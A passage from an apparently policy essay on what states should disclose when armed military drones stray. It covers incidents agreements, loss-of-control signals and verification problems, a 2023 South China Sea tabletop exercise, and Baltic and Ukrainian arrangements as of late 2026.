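|---|---|---|---|
| Payload class, such as "explosive, up to 50 kg" | High: sets the cordon and who may approach | Low: wrecks already show it | Yes |
| Detonation window | High: shows when to leave and when to return | Some, until the window closes | Yes |
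| Last known position and time | High for a search | Some: confirms where jamming worked | Yes |
| Planned route | High while the craft follows it, low after a crash | High, especially if other craft are on it | Yes, for the part that the lost craft has still to cover |
| Full decision logic | Low in an emergency | Very high, for as long as the model is in service | Never needed in full |
| Contact point | High | Very low | No: neighbours need it beforehand |

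These ratings are judgements, and a navy would dispute some of them. It might object that a detonation window tells an enemy how long it has to capture the weapon. That is true, but the enemy would have to reach the weapon first, and few crews will board a boat they expect to explode. If every boat had the same timer setting, an enemy could learn it from one warning, so the owner could vary the setting between launches.

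The last position is sensitive because it can help an enemy judge how well its jammers work, which it can't easily tell otherwise. One position reveals little, but Estonia counted 39 Ukrainian drones in its airspace in 2026, and their last positions together would make a useful map of where links fail. Rounding the positions would reduce this risk without making the search much larger. If searchers already have to cover a circle with a radius of 250 km, as in the earlier example of the lost drone boat, blurring the last position by 20 km increases the search area by only about 17 per cent.

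Sprūds's argument applies best to the route, because it is most useful to both responders and the enemy while the drones are in the air. An owner could still release the last part of a stray drone's route without revealing where the others are going. But if jamming has pushed the drone well off that route, the rest of the plan may be useless to responders, and the owner would reveal a secret without helping them.

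A police control room could use one sentence of a drone's decision logic, such as "it circles until the fuel runs out" or "it keeps going on its last heading", but not the full logic. That sentence is probably the hardest item for a military to release, because it reveals how every craft of the type behaves. Such a disclosure can still be narrow. Latvia's foreign minister, Baiba Braže, settled a question about two stray drones while revealing almost nothing about how they worked. Some European officials had wondered whether the stray drones chose their own targets. Braže replied that the two drones specialists had examined were not of that type, and that anything further was classified, according to PBS's *NATO's Baltic flank in crossfire between Ukrainian drones and Russian targets*.

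Most of the useful facts can therefore stay sealed until something goes wrong. An operating unit could prepare a short card for each launch, listing the payload class, the detonation window and how the craft behaves when it fails, and release only the card for the craft it lost. The contact point has to be shared in advance, but it has almost no military value, so secrecy is a poor reason not to provide it.

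A bigger obstacle, which the card doesn't remove, may be that the owner doesn't want to admit the loss. Most missing drones crash somewhere harmless, so an officer who says nothing and assumes no harm will result will usually be right.

### An incidents agreement for autonomous systems

Rivals have exchanged safety information before. In 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline between their leaders. In 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres and harassment, gave their navies ways to announce ship movements and the presence of submarines, and set up regular consultations. Collisions and near-collisions became fewer and less severe, but Soviet warships were still bumping American ones in the 1980s.

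Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement as a modern version in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). It would be a confidence-building measure, an agreed or unilateral step that lowers the risk of misunderstanding between states. It would set rules for how autonomous craft behave when they meet other forces, mainly in the air and at sea. Countries would share information about planned deployments in disputed areas and consult when questions came up. They could use a hotline to handle incidents as they happened. The agreement wouldn't have to be legally binding, but countries would need to write it down so that they all had the same expectations.

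Behavioural rules are attractive because a rival can check compliance without seeing any code. If an uncrewed boat must give way to a ship on its right, anyone with a radar can see whether it does. Horowitz and Scharre also look for self-enforcing rules, where breaking the rule hurts the violator. An army that refuses to take prisoners, for example, soon faces an enemy that fights to the death.

Another proposal is to mark craft to show how autonomous they are, using paint, lights, flags or a radio broadcast. For a responder, a mark showing that a craft was armed would be more useful than one showing that it was autonomous. "Level of autonomy" is unclear even to experts, and a craft may switch between several levels in one flight.

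If two countries agree to a ceasefire, a craft that has lost its communications link can't receive the order and may carry on fighting. Horowitz and Scharre compare this to the Battle of New Orleans, which armies fought after a peace treaty had ended the War of 1812, because the news travelled too slowly. The proposed hotline would at least let the owner tell the other country which craft it couldn't recall.

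Kahn (2023), in *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare*, argued for a similar agreement. She emphasized the aftermath of an accident, when both countries need an established procedure and a way to step back from a conflict neither wants.

These proposals are meant to stop a collision between rivals from becoming a war. They were not designed for bomb disposal teams, so they cover intentions much more than explosives. States could use a hotline to share a detonation time as easily as an apology, but they would have to write that into the agreement.

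History also suggests when countries would break such rules. Before the First World War, the rules for attacking merchant ships assumed that the attacker was on the surface. A submarine that surfaced to comply was an easy target, which led to unrestricted submarine warfare. A drone that has to broadcast its position is also an easy target, so its owner will probably comply in peacetime and switch the transmitter off when fighting starts.

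### Shugart's exclusion zones and loss-of-control signals

Shugart turned these ideas into proposals for the United States and China. The definitions in the two countries' 2014 memorandum on safe encounters at sea and in the air appear to exclude uncrewed warships. The memorandum tells commanders not to shine lasers at people but doesn't mention blinding a drone's cameras or jamming its control link.

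He recommends starting with a unilateral American declaration, preferably alongside allies, that extends the existing rules to uncrewed craft. The United States would then agree on small amendments with China. A fuller agreement could later set radio frequencies on which crewed ships can reach uncrewed ones and ban putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft. Either side could suspend everything except the nuclear ban at any time.

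*Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024) proposes a way for a country to communicate that one of its craft has "gone rogue" and is no longer under effective control. Transponder code 7400 does something similar for a civil drone, but this message would go to a rival navy. The navy would learn that nobody was choosing the craft's movements, but not what those movements would be or what the craft was carrying.

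Shugart also proposes zones in which uncrewed craft would operate only unarmed. Horowitz and Scharre had pointed out that off-limits areas are most needed where countries dispute the territory, but a country that agrees to keep its forces out may seem to be giving up its claim. To address this, Shugart suggests that countries agree on types of area in advance and name the actual places only when tension rises.

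Responders can't rely on an unarmed zone being free of weapons, because an armed craft that has lost its way could easily drift in from outside.

Under the 2014 memorandum, neither side should board or salvage the other's military vessels without consent. Extending that rule to drones would protect the owner's secrets, but a coast guard would then need permission to tow a drifting armed boat away from a ferry route. The rule would need an exception for danger to life, perhaps with a duty to return the wreck.

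### False signals and claims that nobody can check

A country could send a boat to probe a rival's defences and then claim to have lost control of it. The rival couldn't look inside the boat to check whether this was true. Shugart lists several facts that outsiders can't readily verify, including whether a craft is under remote control or autonomous, who owns it, and what rules it follows in an emergency. The facts he lists as verifiable include position, movement, markings, broadcasts and, for some craft, whether they carry weapons. Outsiders therefore can't readily verify most of a craft's failure behaviour, and much of its payload is also hard to verify because a warhead inside the hull isn't visible.

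Suppose that a navy meets 1,000 foreign drone boats in a quiet year. One has lost control and signals this, and another sends the same signal as cover for a probe, so a signal has a 50 per cent chance of being true. In a crisis, the other side might send 10 such probes in every 1,000 encounters. If there is still one real failure, only one signal in 11, or about 9 per cent, is true, even though the transmitters work as before.

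Horowitz and Scharre accept that optional signals are believable only if countries have strong reasons to tell the truth. They add that a trusted but misunderstood signal could be more dangerous than no signal. One way to discourage false signals is to agree that anyone nearby may disable or sink a craft that sends a loss-of-control signal. A country that sent a false one would then probably lose its boat, though this wouldn't deter anyone willing to sacrifice a cheap boat.

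Cross-checking is more dependable. Shugart suggests comparing a craft's broadcasts with data from other sensors, which would expose a boat that reports drifting while it steers steadily towards a port. States can also check some claims about failure afterwards, as Romania did when it matched the explosions at sea with Ukraine's count of four boats. If an owner's reported detonation times prove right several times, its next report will be easier to believe.

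Responders can safely act on an owner's warning without trusting the owner, but they should check a reassurance. If Ukraine says that a boat will explode at ten, they should clear the pier even though the warning may be mistaken. If it says that the boat is unarmed, somebody should still check before a tug goes alongside. Too many false warnings would be disruptive, and a hostile country could close a port with a phone call, so warnings have to come through a known contact.

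Jamming may also block the signal, and a craft following a false position won't detect the need to send one. The owner's duty officer may then be the only source of information left.

### The South China Sea exercise

CNAS and the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, tested Shugart's draft measures in a tabletop exercise in 2023. The players included current and former American officials, serving and retired officers, diplomats, academics and staff from AI laboratories. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* gives a participant's account. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, was not a neutral observer, since it had given the project $100,000 and helped to arrange another $100,000.

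Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs Hoover's wargaming programme, ran the exercise, which was set in 2030. China was holding live-fire drills around the Spratly Islands, and the United States had sent ships and aircraft to support the Philippines. Both sides had large numbers of uncrewed craft in the area. The organisers divided the players into groups, told each group to assume a different set of measures was already in force, and asked how the crisis might develop.

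Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reports that the players concluded the United States and its allies should adopt the measures even if China refused to, or agreed and then cheated. A driver who follows the rules can still meet a reckless one, but has fewer accidents than if both are reckless. Shugart said the United States probably wouldn't give much away by publishing its rules, since it would likely program its craft that way anyway. This is a good answer to concerns about secrecy for collision-avoidance rules, but a poor one for how a craft behaves under jamming, which an enemy can't learn from a rule about giving way.

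The exercise was less encouraging about a full crisis, in which Shugart concluded that one or both sides might set the measures aside, partly because uncrewed craft are useful for confrontation. A government can harass or destroy a drone to show resolve without killing anyone, and the other side can accept the loss without going to war. Shugart calls this a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation, and rules that protect drones from harassment would remove that option.

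Naval missile warfare also gives a large advantage to the side that strikes effectively first, so neither side wants to wait for a hotline call to go through. According to Shugart, China tends to treat military communication links as a reward for good American behaviour, so the hotline may be unavailable when it is needed. A government that catches its rival breaking an agreement may also feel justified in escalating further than it would have without the agreement.

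Exercises like this are useful for finding badly drafted rules and options that nobody had considered, but they can't measure how likely a war is or how much a hotline reduces the risk. The players were imagining a crisis, so they didn't face exhaustion, casualties or an angry public, and Founders Pledge lists no Chinese officials among them. With only a few groups and one scenario, a single forceful player could change the result. The historical record is also ambiguous, because the two navies might have had fewer collisions after 1972 anyway as relations improved.

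One participant guessed that people had spent more hours on such measures that day than in all the time before it. Even if that is an exaggeration, it suggests that policymakers have little earlier work to build on. A cheaper exercise would be more useful to responders. The organisers could give a duty officer a scenario in which an armed drone is missing, the file on it is classified and a neighbouring state is on the telephone, then record how long it takes to release a detonation time.

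### What states had adopted by late 2026

No public agreement seems to require a country to tell its neighbours when it loses control of an armed drone. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) still describes the incidents agreement as something countries could negotiate. The main multilateral measure is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which 60 countries have endorsed. It consists of general principles and provides no contact for a port authority to call.

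The United States and China have adopted something close to another idea from Horowitz and Scharre's 2021 list. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. Both governments probably intended to do that already, which helps explain why they could agree.

Countries near the war in Ukraine have made more practical progress. Romania has a direct naval channel with Ukraine. Latvia has signed a drone deal, and Kyiv Post reports that Ukrainian experts will assess Latvia's air defences and recommend equipment. Zelenskyy has said such deals also cover stray drones, so a warning procedure would fit naturally into them.

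In late August, Germany's interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, announced that the countries around the Baltic Sea planned a joint task force to exchange information about drones quickly, according to InternetUA's *Країни Балтійського моря створять оперативну групу для захисту від дронів* (2026). The need for one was clear on the night of 11 November, when one of three drones that entered Latvia came from Lithuania and flew on towards Estonia, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Naktī uz 11. novembri Latvijas gaisa telpā ielidojuši trīs bezpilota lidaparāti*.
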